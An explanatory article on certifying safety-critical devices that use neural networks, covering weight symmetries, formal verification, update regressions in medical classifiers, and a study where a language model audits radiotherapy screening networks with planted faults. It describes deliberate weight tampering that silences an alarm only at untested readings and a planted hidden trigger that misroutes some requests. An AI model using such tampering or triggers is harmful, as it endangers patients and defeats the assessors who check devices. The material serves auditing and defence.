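# Certifying safety-critical devices whose behaviour changes with neural network weights

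## How weights determine what a device does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through many examples. Some safety-critical devices, whose wrong output can injure or kill, now contain neural networks. Examples are software that reads medical scans, automated vehicles and prototype aircraft equipment. Before such a device goes into service, an authority or assessor normally has to certify, based on evidence, that it meets stated requirements.

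The maker can change what the device does by loading new weights, without altering its code. The new weights may correct a fault, but they may also cause errors in cases that the old version handled correctly. Failing memory or an attacker can change the weights too. Certification practice developed around code that people write and other people can read, and nobody can read weights in that way. Assessors can instead test the network, prove mathematical statements about it, limit in advance which changes the maker may release, or require a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the network during use and can hand control to a simpler backup. What each of these methods can catch depends on how weights produce behaviour, as a very small network can illustrate.

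### From numbers to a decision

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and in a feed-forward network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, with no loops. Layer i takes the previous layer's outputs hᵢ₋₁ and computes hᵢ = relu(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), though the last layer usually leaves out the relu. Wᵢ holds the multipliers and bᵢ the biases, and together these are called the weights. A fixed rule then turns the last layer's outputs into a decision. A classifier usually picks the class with the largest output, and a warning device compares its output with a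 threshold.

Take an alarm that must sound when a sensor reading x, a whole number from 0 to 10, is 3 or more. Two hidden units (units between input and output) are enough:

y = relu(x − 2) − relu(x − 3), with an alarm when y is at least 0.5.

Unit A computes relu(x − 2) and unit B computes relu(x − 3). Both give 0 for readings up to 2. At 3, A gives 1 and B still gives 0. Above 3 they grow at the same rate, so their difference, y, stays at 1. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) uses the same construction to make an exact step at any whole number, and adds units that combine several steps into one rule.

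The alarm has six weights. Unit A has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of 1. For unit B, these values are 1, −3 and −1. If A's bias changes from −2 to −1, A gives 1 and B gives 0 at a reading of 2, so the alarm sounds one reading too early. If A's bias changes to −3 instead, the units' outputs cancel at every reading, so the alarm never sounds.

Swapping the two units, by contrast, leaves every output the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The swap changes both biases and both outgoing weights, which are four of the six numbers. Only the incoming weights stay the same, since both are 1. A large change in weights can therefore leave the device's behaviour unchanged, even though a small one can alter it.

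Errors can also appear a long way from the threshold. Suppose B's outgoing weight becomes −1.1 instead of −1. From 3 upwards, y is now 1 − 0.1(x − 3), which is 1 at a reading of 3, 0.5 at 8 and 0.4 at 9. The alarm works up to 8 and is silent at 9 and 10. A tester who tried only readings around 3 would find nothing wrong. If the weight is −(1 + d), where d is positive, the alarm is silent above 3 + 0.5/d, so smaller errors cause failures at higher readings. When d is 0.01, the alarm fails only above 53, beyond any reading this sensor reports.

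### Why comparing weights line by line does not work

When a programmer edits ordinary code, a comparison tool lists the changed lines. A reviewer can read each one, look up the requirement it serves and choose which tests to rerun. This works because a reader can mostly work out what a line of code means from the line and its surroundings.

The same comparison on weights would flag the harmless swap in four places and the faulty bias in one. Swapping is an instance of permutation: the units of a hidden layer can stand in any order, provided each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. ReLU networks have a second freedom, positive rescaling. For any positive s, relu(s·z) equals s·relu(z), so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by s, divide its outgoing weights by s, and leave the function as it was. Unit A could hold 4, −8 and 0.25 instead of 1, −2 and 1. Cha, Kim and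 colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, put both freedoms in one line. If unit j has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v, the new values are

(w′ⱼ, b′ⱼ, v′ⱼ) = (sⱼ·w_π(j), sⱼ·b_π(j), v_π(j)/sⱼ),

where π is the reordering. A hidden layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, and each unit has an unlimited choice of scales.

Other network designs also allow weight changes that leave the output the same. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), the signs of the weights into and out of a tanh unit can be flipped together, and the attention layers of transformers (the design behind language models) allow a whole family of matrix changes. Larger networks also allow the changes that their parts allow.

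Cha and colleagues measured how badly this can mislead someone who looks only at the weights. They trained small ReLU networks that each encoded a picture of one of six shapes, and then trained a program to name the shape from summary statistics of the weights. On 120 test networks it was right 96.7% of the time. After the researchers had permuted and rescaled the units, which left every picture the same, it was right 24.2% of the time; 87 correct answers had become wrong and no wrong answer had become right. A program that ignored the weights and queried each network at 81 points scored 100% both times. (Researchers have also asked language models to read weights, and *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) lists several studies that put such readers through similar function-preserving edits.)

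Cha and colleagues partly remedy this by scaling each unit so that its incoming weights and bias together have length 1, then sorting the units into a fixed order. Two networks that differ only by permutation and rescaling come out identical. With scaling alone, the statistics program kept an accuracy of 97.5% through the same edits. An inspector who scaled and sorted both versions before comparing them would find that the swapped alarm is the old alarm.

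It would not help much with a real update, though. Different weights can give the same function in ways other than permutation and rescaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) reviews work that found further redundancies even in networks with one hidden layer. For example, if the alarm had a third unit, relu(x − 20), its outgoing weight could be anything, because the unit stays at zero for every reading up to 10. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies conditions under which the function does fix the weights, up to order and scale. Even where such conditions hold, the inspector could learn from a sorted list of differences that the function has changed, but not on which inputs or whether the change is dangerous.

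### How weights change during a device's life

A manufacturer may change a network's weights deliberately, by retraining, pruning or quantising it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) lists all three among the occasions for comparing two networks. Faults and attacks can also change the weights.

- Retraining produces a new network, often from more or better data. If it starts from fresh random numbers, the units usually end up in a different order and with different roles, so matching old weights to new ones means little.
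- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network and usually shifts nearly all its weights, most of them slightly.
- Pruning removes weights or whole units to make the network smaller and faster.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it.
- Memory faults flip single bits in the stored weights. A flipped bit can change a number's sign or its size by a large factor.
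- Tampering is deliberate. An attacker can alter weights inside the device or in the update file on its way there, and can choose alterations that ordinary tests are unlikely to reach. The −1.1 above would do for someone who wanted the alarm silent only at high readings.

Most of these can be harmless or ruinous to the alarm, depending on where they fall:

| Kind of change | What happens to the six weights | Readings that set off the alarm |
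|---|---|---|
| None | A: 1, −2, 1; B: 1, −3, −1 | 3 to 10 |
| Fine-tuning | A: 1.1, −2.2, 0.9; B: 0.9, −2.8, −1.1 | 3 to 10 |
| Pruning | Unit B disappears | 3 to 10 |
| Pruning | Unit A disappears | none |
| Quantisation | B's bias goes from −3 to −2 | none |
| Memory fault | A's bias goes from −2 to 2 | 0 to 10 |
| Memory fault | B's outgoing weight goes from −1 to 1 | 3 to 10 |

Whether a weight is right depends on the other weights. The fine-tuned alarm contains the same −1.1 weight that silenced the original at 9 and 10, but it doesn't silence this one because B's incoming weight has dropped to 0.9, which compensates.

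The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes networks that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency expects every new version of a fixed network to go through safety assurance again, and accepts that this limits how often a maker can update it. Checking each version is not possible for networks that keep learning in service, and the FAA treats their assurance as a research topic.

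### What certification asks for, and where weights break the chain

The traditional demands are strictest for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the governing standard, developers write down requirements, link each one to the code that implements it, test the code against the requirements, and control every later change. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) describes how, at the standard's most demanding level, developers trace every system requirement through more detailed software requirements to source code and test cases, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works correctly.

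The alarm would pass easily if it were written as ordinary code. The requirement "sound the alarm at readings of 3 or more" traces to one line, `if x >= 3`, and that line traces back to the requirement. Tests at 2 and 3 check the boundary. If someone later changes the 3 to a 2, the reviewer sees which requirement the change affects.

In the network version, no single weight implements the requirement. An engineer can explain six numbers, but not the many thousands that training produces. The FAA writes that for a learned implementation the links between levels "are broken". The designer cannot derive requirements that describe the weights directly, or show that the weights cover the requirements one level up.

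Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data, not from written "shall" statements. People also cannot interpret the weights well enough to link them to requirements. Testing is less effective too, partly because the usual measures of how much of the software a test has exercised lose their meaning. The engineers add that the network is trained on powerful computers but then run on a small onboard processor with different software, which can introduce small discrepancies. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly warned a conference of aviation directors that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, and that such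 systems may be sensitive to model updates.

Some parts of the chain still work. A maker can freeze a set of weights, record the data and the training run that produced it, and use a checksum (a short number computed from a file) to confirm that the device holds exactly that set. The checksum reveals that weights have changed, but not what the change does. The FAA expects the underlying regulations to be adequate for fixed networks too. They require a designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure stay acceptable. But there is no accepted way to produce that evidence for a neural network. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA. They replace the line-by-line trail with structured arguments that a system has three properties: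 intent (the requirements capture what people need), correctness (the system meets them) and innocuity (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm).

### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

If assessors cannot read the weights, they can only inspect the network's input-output behaviour, which is the output it gives for each possible input. To judge this behaviour, they need a specification that states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The alarm's specification is that, for every whole number x from 0 to 10, y is at least 0.5 if x is 3 or more, and below 0.5 otherwise.

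Formal verification either proves that the network meets the specification for every input in the stated region or finds a counterexample, an input for which it does not. For the original alarm, the proof has two cases, which together cover every input. Up to a reading of 2, both units give zero, so y is 0. From 3 upwards, y is (x − 2) − (x − 3), which is 1. For the version with −1.1, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.1(x − 3) from 3 upwards, and x = 9 is a counterexample. Permuting or rescaling the units does not change either result, because verification depends only on the function the network computes.

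A verifier is sound if it never approves a faulty network, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A program that tries a few readings and approves the network when they pass is not sound. Interval bounds, a common shortcut, are sound but incomplete. For readings from 3 to 10, unit A lies between 1 and 8 and unit B between 0 and 7. Treating the two as independent gives a range of −6 to 8 for y, although its true value is always 1, so the method cannot approve the alarm and returns "unknown". Splitting the readings into smaller ranges tightens the bound. On a range of width w, it becomes 1 − w to 1 + w, so ranges half a unit wide are narrow enough for the method to approve the alarm. Many real verifiers combine bounding and splitting in this way.

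The field takes soundness seriously, as the scoring rules of its annual competition show. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

An edit to a network's weights can raise its test score and still break a safety requirement, so a high score can't replace a check against the specification. Gross had a language model write the weights of a small network that steered a simulated taxi. The taxi had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal moves, and the share of situations in which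 the network chose such a move rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Storm, a program that computes such probabilities from a model of the task, detected the fault, and one more edit repaired it. This happened in one run of 24, on a toy problem, so it is weak evidence of how often updates go wrong.

One drawback of proofs is that they can take a lot of computing time. Each ReLU unit is either at zero or active, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

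The other is the specification itself, because nobody can write down in numbers which arrays of pixels show a tumour. Teuber and colleagues regard the question of what a network should do as at most partly solved, and they point to equivalence as easier to state. Equivalence requires the new network to agree with the old one on a given region of inputs, either within a numerical tolerance or in the class it chooses. A network can meet the second condition without meeting the first. For example, pruning unit B leaves every alarm decision unchanged but raises y at a reading of 10 from 1 to 8. Equivalence also preserves any errors the old network had. An update that corrects one of them has to disagree with the old version somewhere, so its maker has to state on which inputs the two may differ.

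## Retrained medical image classifiers with equal test scores

Makers of medical image classifiers rely heavily on test scores because they have no exact specification to check against. They keep some labelled images out of training and count how many the finished network classifies correctly. A retrained network can match the old one's score on these held-out images without being interchangeable with it.

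D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested that assumption on two kinds of medical classifier in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They first trained several networks to classify diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The networks scored almost the same on the usual test set, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Classifiers of skin conditions, retrained in the same way, also scored similarly on the usual test but diverged when tested under other conditions.

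D'Amour and colleagues named the problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

### Why the same training produces different networks

The alarm from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose its training data contain readings only from 0 to 8. The correct alarm gets all of them right, and so does the faulty one with an outgoing weight of −1.1, which goes silent only at 9 and 10. Any outgoing weight from −1 to −1.1 gives the right answer on every reading up to 8, so all these alarms also score 100% on held-out readings from the same range.

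An image classifier has millions of weights and far more room for this. A retinal network might respond to the damage itself, or to some texture that happens to accompany the damage in pictures from familiar cameras. Both habits give the right answer on familiar pictures, but the second may fail on a new camera. The training data do not settle which habit the network picks up, so the random starting weights and the order of the examples can decide it. (Researchers have planted shortcuts of this sort on purpose in a radiotherapy screening network.)

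Training twice with the same random seed does not always give the same network. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* reports two training runs with the same seed that reached accuracies of 96.48% and 96.38%. Some operations on graphics processors have no deterministic version, so tiny rounding differences can arise and grow during training. A maker who wants to ship the network that passed the tests therefore has to keep its weights, because retraining may produce slightly different ones.

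### How much retrained medical models vary

The largest recent study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), trained 1,500 classifiers on CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Each combination of data set and network design had 50 classifiers, which differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

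The 50% figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest, and the breast ultrasound set had only 546 training images. Networks also tend to disagree more when they make more errors. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many cases as either gets wrong, provided their confidence scores match how often they are right. In the paper's own experiments, a larger network raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points.

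The 50 networks in each group may also have differed in quality. When the researchers compared confidence intervals for overall accuracy, they could distinguish only two of the networks from the best in their group. A more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, separated many more. For one design on CT scans, only 12.2% of the networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Choosing the best network after seeing the results exaggerates such gaps, but some of the variation probably reflects real differences in quality.

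Smaller studies also report mixed results on whether retraining changes test scores. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The share of infected samples it detected ranged from 79.6% to 88.5% across five seeds. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), by contrast, found that two of four chest X-ray models had almost the same average score under three new seeds. However, a steady average is little evidence that the results for individual patients stayed the same.

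Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how retraining affects individuals, using networks that estimate a patient's risk from a few numbers instead of an image. They trained each network 100 times. With 500 simulated patients in the training data, changing the seed barely changed overall accuracy. But for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of a person's risk estimates spanned 13.7 percentage points on average. When the researchers drew new training patients for every run, the span was 49 points. On these figures, the choice of data matters much more than the seed, although the researchers describe the two effects as comparable in size. The difference matters for updates, which usually bring new data. With 5,000 patients, redrawn for every run, the span fell to about 15 points.

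### New errors and training to avoid them

For someone who relies on a device, the worrying cases are those the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Researchers call these new errors "negative flips" or "regressions". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured them on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of all images with no gain in accuracy.

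Published comparisons of medical products often omit the errors that a new version introduces. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Of the 737 cancers found by screening, the old version gave its highest risk score to 642 and the new version to 689. Of 200 cancers found between screening rounds, the old version gave that score to 90 and the new version to 89. These totals show a clear gain in the first group, but not how many women lost a high score. That number could be from 0 to 48 in the first group and from 1 to 90 in the second.

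Makers can train a new version to avoid new errors. The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective whenever the new network's outputs move away from the old network's:

penalty = Σᵢ (α + β·cᵢ) · distance(new outputᵢ, old outputᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the old network classified training image i correctly and 0 if it did not. With their settings, α = 1 and β = 5, moving away from the old network costs six times as much where the old network was right.

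The table gives their results for two kinds of update, as percentages of test images. Corrections are images that the old network got wrong and the new one gets right. Their percentage can be calculated from the other figures as the old error rate minus the new one, plus the new errors.

| Update | Training | New errors | Corrections | Total error of new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and design | Ordinary | 6.44 | 6.39 | 30.29 |
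| Same data and design | Focal distillation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 30.47 |
| Twice as many training images | Ordinary | 3.98 | 8.91 | 23.65 |
| Twice as many training images | Focal distillation | 2.85 | 6.53 | 24.77 |

The first kind of update brought no improvement even without the method. There, the method removed almost two thirds of the new errors with a very small loss of accuracy. In the second kind, it avoided about 1.1 new errors per 100 images but also lost about 2.4 corrections. Whether that trade-off is acceptable in medicine depends on which patients the avoided errors and the lost corrections would affect.

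In the later paper *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied updates that add new classes to an image classifier. Their method trains the final network using both the old network and a separately trained new one, and makes it keep a wider margin around the old classes. On ImageNet, the method cut new errors from 9.15% to 6.09%, while total error barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%.

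New errors fell further, to 1.70%, when Yan and colleagues replaced each version with an average of 16 networks, but the device would have to run all 16. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises another approach, which keeps the old network running alongside the new one and, for each case, chooses between their answers or combines them. An assessor would then have to examine both networks and the rule for choosing. Starting from the old weights is not enough, since Yan and colleagues still found new errors after fine-tuning. None of these experiments used medical images, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to medical classifiers.

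### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose a maker runs an old and a new classifier on the same 10,000 cases and gets these counts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,460 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 460 |

Both versions score 95%. The usual way to compare them is McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. If b cases are newly right and c are newly wrong, the test statistic is

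χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If the two versions are equally accurate overall, each of these cases is as likely to go one way as the other, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here χ² is (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0, so the test detects no difference. It would also be 0 if 400 cases were newly right and 400 newly wrong. This result is correct, because the test compares accuracy and the accuracies are equal, but it does not measure how many patients the update harms.

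A statistically significant improvement can still come with new errors. If the new version had corrected 60 cases instead of 40, χ² would be 20² / 100 = 4, which is significant, but the new version would still be wrong about the same 40 patients the old version got right. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports a similar pattern, though it compares software with radiologists rather than two software versions. Of 454 cancers, the software found 66 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 38 that the software missed. The software was significantly more sensitive (p = 0.009), but someone who relied on it alone would miss those 38.

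A maker can instead report the new errors. Forty in 10,000 is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.54%. Separating missed disease from false alarms also helps. If the 40 new errors are missed cancers and the 40 corrections are avoided false alarms, the update is probably a bad one, even though accuracy has not changed. Forty may also be low. By the rule that Lockfisch and colleagues cite, two independently trained yes-or-no classifiers with 95% accuracy would disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 cases, and about 250 of those would be new errors.

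McNemar's test also assumes that the maker chose the two versions before seeing the results. Makers often train many candidates and pick the one that scores best, so its score is partly luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of selection misleads, mostly with decision-tree models. When any gain on the validation data was enough for acceptance, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the old model on fresh data. For gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Choosing the update on one part of the data, judging it on another and requiring a clear margin cut the overall share to 1.7% or less.

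Finding no significant harm is weak evidence that an update is safe, because a small or noisy test rarely detects harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an update. The first releases it if the test finds no significant harm. The second, a non-inferiority test, releases it only if the data show that any loss stays within a stated tolerance. In one calculation, an update lowers the score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The first rule releases this update 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. But the second rule needs a lot of data. On real images of handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including ones that had raised average accuracy, because there were too few test cases to show that they were safe.

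### What a clean test result can establish

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a device with no failures in 3,000 cases probably has a failure rate below 0.1%. If it reads a million scans a year, it could still fail on up to 1,000 of them. To bring this bound down to one in a million, the maker would need about three million cases without a failure.

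The same rule can bound the rate of new errors. If the old version got 3,000 test cases right and the new version also gets all of them right, new errors probably affect less than 0.1% of such cases. This bound holds only for cases like those in the test, and each new set of weights needs a new test. Several images of one patient do not count as independent cases, and the rule no longer applies to test images that the maker has used to choose between candidate versions.

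Held-out testing is good at finding errors that are common in the kinds of cases the test set includes, but it often misses rare errors and cannot find errors that occur only under conditions missing from the test set. A good average score can also hide a serious problem in a small group of patients.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a case of that last problem. They studied models that rank emergency patients by how likely they are to need admission to hospital. These were linear and decision-tree models, not neural networks. One update added laboratory results, which only some patients have, and it improved the ranking overall. But only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results appeared in the top fifth of the list, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining without the new data. The researchers found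 almost the same drop at a second hospital. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results undid most or all of the harm with almost no downside, but a maker would have to check this group separately to know the fix was needed.

According to Siddappa and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated retraining changed predictions more for some social and demographic groups than for others, and that overall scores could fail to show this.

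A maker can similarly test a classifier under changed conditions by collecting images from another hospital or camera, or altering existing images in ways that should not affect the diagnosis, and checking whether the answers hold. Testing the result of a single training run may not be enough. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours, using scans from outside their training data. For the tumour core, versions of one component that differed only in their random seed were as far apart as the two systems.

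Such tests soon run short of cases. If only 60 of the 3,000 failure-free cases came from one camera, then by the rule of three the failure rate for that camera could still be as high as about 5%. Even with 300 failure-free images, it could be as high as 1%. The maker also has to think of the right groups and conditions to test, and if it agrees tests for future updates with a regulator, it has to do this before knowing where a new version will fail.

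## A radiotherapy screening network with planted faults

Tests of a retrained classifier miss errors that arise under conditions nobody thought to include. An assessor who could find faults in the weights would not have to guess those conditions. To test this approach, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans and planted faults in most of the networks. They gave a language model the weights and the written screening rules and asked it to find and repair the faults. Because the rules were exact, the researchers could check every answer.

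### Four rules for a planning request

A request for a head-and-neck plan sets a minimum dose for the region around the tumour (the target) and limits for nearby organs. Software can draw up many plans automatically, but some requests contain goals that no plan can meet, and a physicist has to deal with those. Each network took in eight numbers describing a request and computed a score. A score above 0 escalated the request to a physicist and a physician, and any other score sent it to automated planning. The protocol required escalation if, and only if, at least one of four rules applied:

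- Cap rule: the dose that 95% of the target must receive is higher than the maximum for any part of the target.
- Mandible rule: covering the target would push more than 0.1 cc of the jawbone, or mandible, over its limit.
- Cord rule: the limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose achievable in that patient.
- Missing-structure rule: a goal names an organ that is absent from the patient's set of outlined structures.

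The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. Each network had 433 weights, with 144 in the first layer, 272 in the second and 17 in the output layer. A few lines of ordinary code could apply the four rules exactly, so the networks stand in for ones whose intended behaviour is much harder to write down.

### A rule that the training data hid

One of Nusrat and Nusrat's examples shows how a network can fail to learn a rule. A request prescribes 66.5 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to 95% of the target and limits the mandible to 53.1 Gy. Suppose the target is 150 cc and includes 15.3 cc of mandible. The coverage goal allows 5% of the target, or 7.5 cc, to receive less than 66.5 Gy. Even if all of that 7.5 cc is mandible, the remaining 7.8 cc of mandible must still receive at least 66.5 Gy. No plan can meet both requirements, so the network should escalate the request.

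The researchers trained four pilot networks on 60,000 requests in which the mandible rule applied only when the cap rule did too. This misleading link in the data, called a confound, meant that a network could get every training request right by checking the cap and ignoring the mandible, and all four networks did so. They caught none of the test requests in which only the mandible rule applied, but they caught every request that needed escalation in the other test groups. Held-out requests from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the fault, because the mandible rule would never have applied alone in those requests either.

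The main experiment used 21 networks, three for each of seven conditions. In four conditions, the training data hid one rule behind another: cap behind cord, mandible behind cap, cord behind missing structure, and missing structure behind cap. In the fifth, the training labels followed an outdated cord rule, which escalated a request only when the cord limit was more than 3 Gy below the achievable dose. In the sixth, a hidden trigger sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The last three networks had no planted fault and made at most 3 errors each on 416,809 test requests.

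### An audit from the weights and the protocol

The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. It received the protocol, a description of the inputs and the full list of weights, but no example requests and no tools, so it could not run the network. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any requests where the network did not, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would correct the network. Nusrat and Nusrat counted a fault as found only if Claude's description proved correct on the test requests and covered at least half of the failures the fault caused.

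Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). It succeeded on all 12 networks with a hidden rule, all three with the shifted cord threshold, and one of the three with a trigger. It could not have done this by guessing from the protocol. When the researchers withheld the weights and asked three times for its best judgment, it picked the mandible rule every time and predicted the opposite fault, a network that escalated too many requests.

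It had more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of the five, which included two from the pilot, without being pressed for a verdict, after 16 and 38 minutes. When an audit in the main experiment reached 45 minutes or used up its output limit twice, the researchers demanded a verdict. Under that pressure the model cleared a third network, though it called its answer tentative, and raised a false alarm on a fourth. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. The comparison is not quite fair, because a safety filter in the interface interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, against one of 23 audits of networks with hidden rules or shifted thresholds. Nusrat and Nusrat still consider this the result that matters most for clinical use, because an auditor that can't reliably confirm that a network is sound can't release it.

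Opus 5.5 correctly reported the mandible fault in all four pilot networks, but each time it missed a second fault that nobody had planted. Among requests whose only problem was a missing structure, the networks sent about a quarter to automated planning.

### Simple statistics that reveal the same faults

Nusrat and Nusrat found that two short calculations on the weights, with no language model, could pick out the same hidden rules and shifted thresholds.

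The first looks for inputs that a network doesn't use. If the mandible inputs don't help a network fit its training data, the weights leading out of them tend to stay small. For each input, the researchers took the square root of the sum of its squared first-layer weights, then averaged the results over the inputs belonging to each rule. The rule with the smallest average was the suspect. This was correct for all 20 networks with a hidden rule, including the pilot and four larger networks, but wrong for all the networks with a shifted threshold or a trigger.

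The second finds the point at which a unit switches on. Take a first-layer unit that compares the achievable cord dose with the cord limit. The networks receive doses in units of 10 Gy, so if the limit is d Gy too low, the unit computes approximately

relu(w·d/10 + b), which rises above zero at d = −10b/w.

With the correct rule, the earliest such unit should switch on near 0 Gy. It switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy in the three networks with the shifted threshold, and at 0.03 Gy or less in every other network that had such a unit. Opus 5.5 described doing the same calculation in its answers.

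The researchers chose both statistics after they knew which faults to look for, which is a large advantage. The first statistic also flags a possible fault in every network, even a healthy one, so it cannot show that a network is free of faults. Opus 5.5 had to choose its own checks without knowing the kind of fault. But every hidden rule and shifted threshold it found was visible in single units, and the experiment included none spread over several units.

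### Testing found every fault

Since the protocol can be written as code, the researchers also compared its decisions with each network's on 399,528 requests spread over the whole range of inputs. Networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold made between 10,523 and 76,876 errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the healthy ones made 0 to 3. Testing all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds.

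They also tried black-box testing, in which Opus 5.5 saw the protocol but not the weights. It could send the network up to three batches of 50 requests of its own design and see the scores. The table compares the methods on the main set of networks.

| Method | Hidden rules found | Shifted thresholds found | Triggers found | Healthy networks cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reading weights | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3, one under pressure |
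| Statistic suited to the fault | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not applicable |
| Black-box testing | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Testing against the protocol | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Black-box testing took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. Both methods had trouble finding triggers. The trigger networks were wrong on about one in 1,000 of the test requests, so 150 requests chosen at random would include a failure only 12% to 16% of the time. Black-box testing found one trigger, and Opus 5.5 found another in the weights of a different network. Opus 5.5 described a range of volumes 4.5 times too wide, and the researchers could credit its finding only because they had sampled that range densely.

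### What the repairs changed and broke

All 16 correct diagnoses came with a repair that removed the planted fault. The repairs changed between 1 and 53 weights, with a median of 3. For the shifted threshold, Opus 5.5 changed only the biases of one to three units, which moved their switch-on points back. Repairing a hidden mandible rule was more involved. In the pilot networks, Opus 5.5 took two first-layer units that were almost never active and made one respond to the dose conflict and the other to the volume of bone. It then set a second-layer unit to switch on only when both were active.

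The usual alternative is fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each faulty network on 200,000 requests labelled using the protocol, once with a short training run and once with a longer one. They also wrote a script that added a detector for whichever rule they specified as broken. The table shows the new errors each kind of repair introduced among 416,809 test requests.

| Repair | Weights changed, of 433 | New errors |
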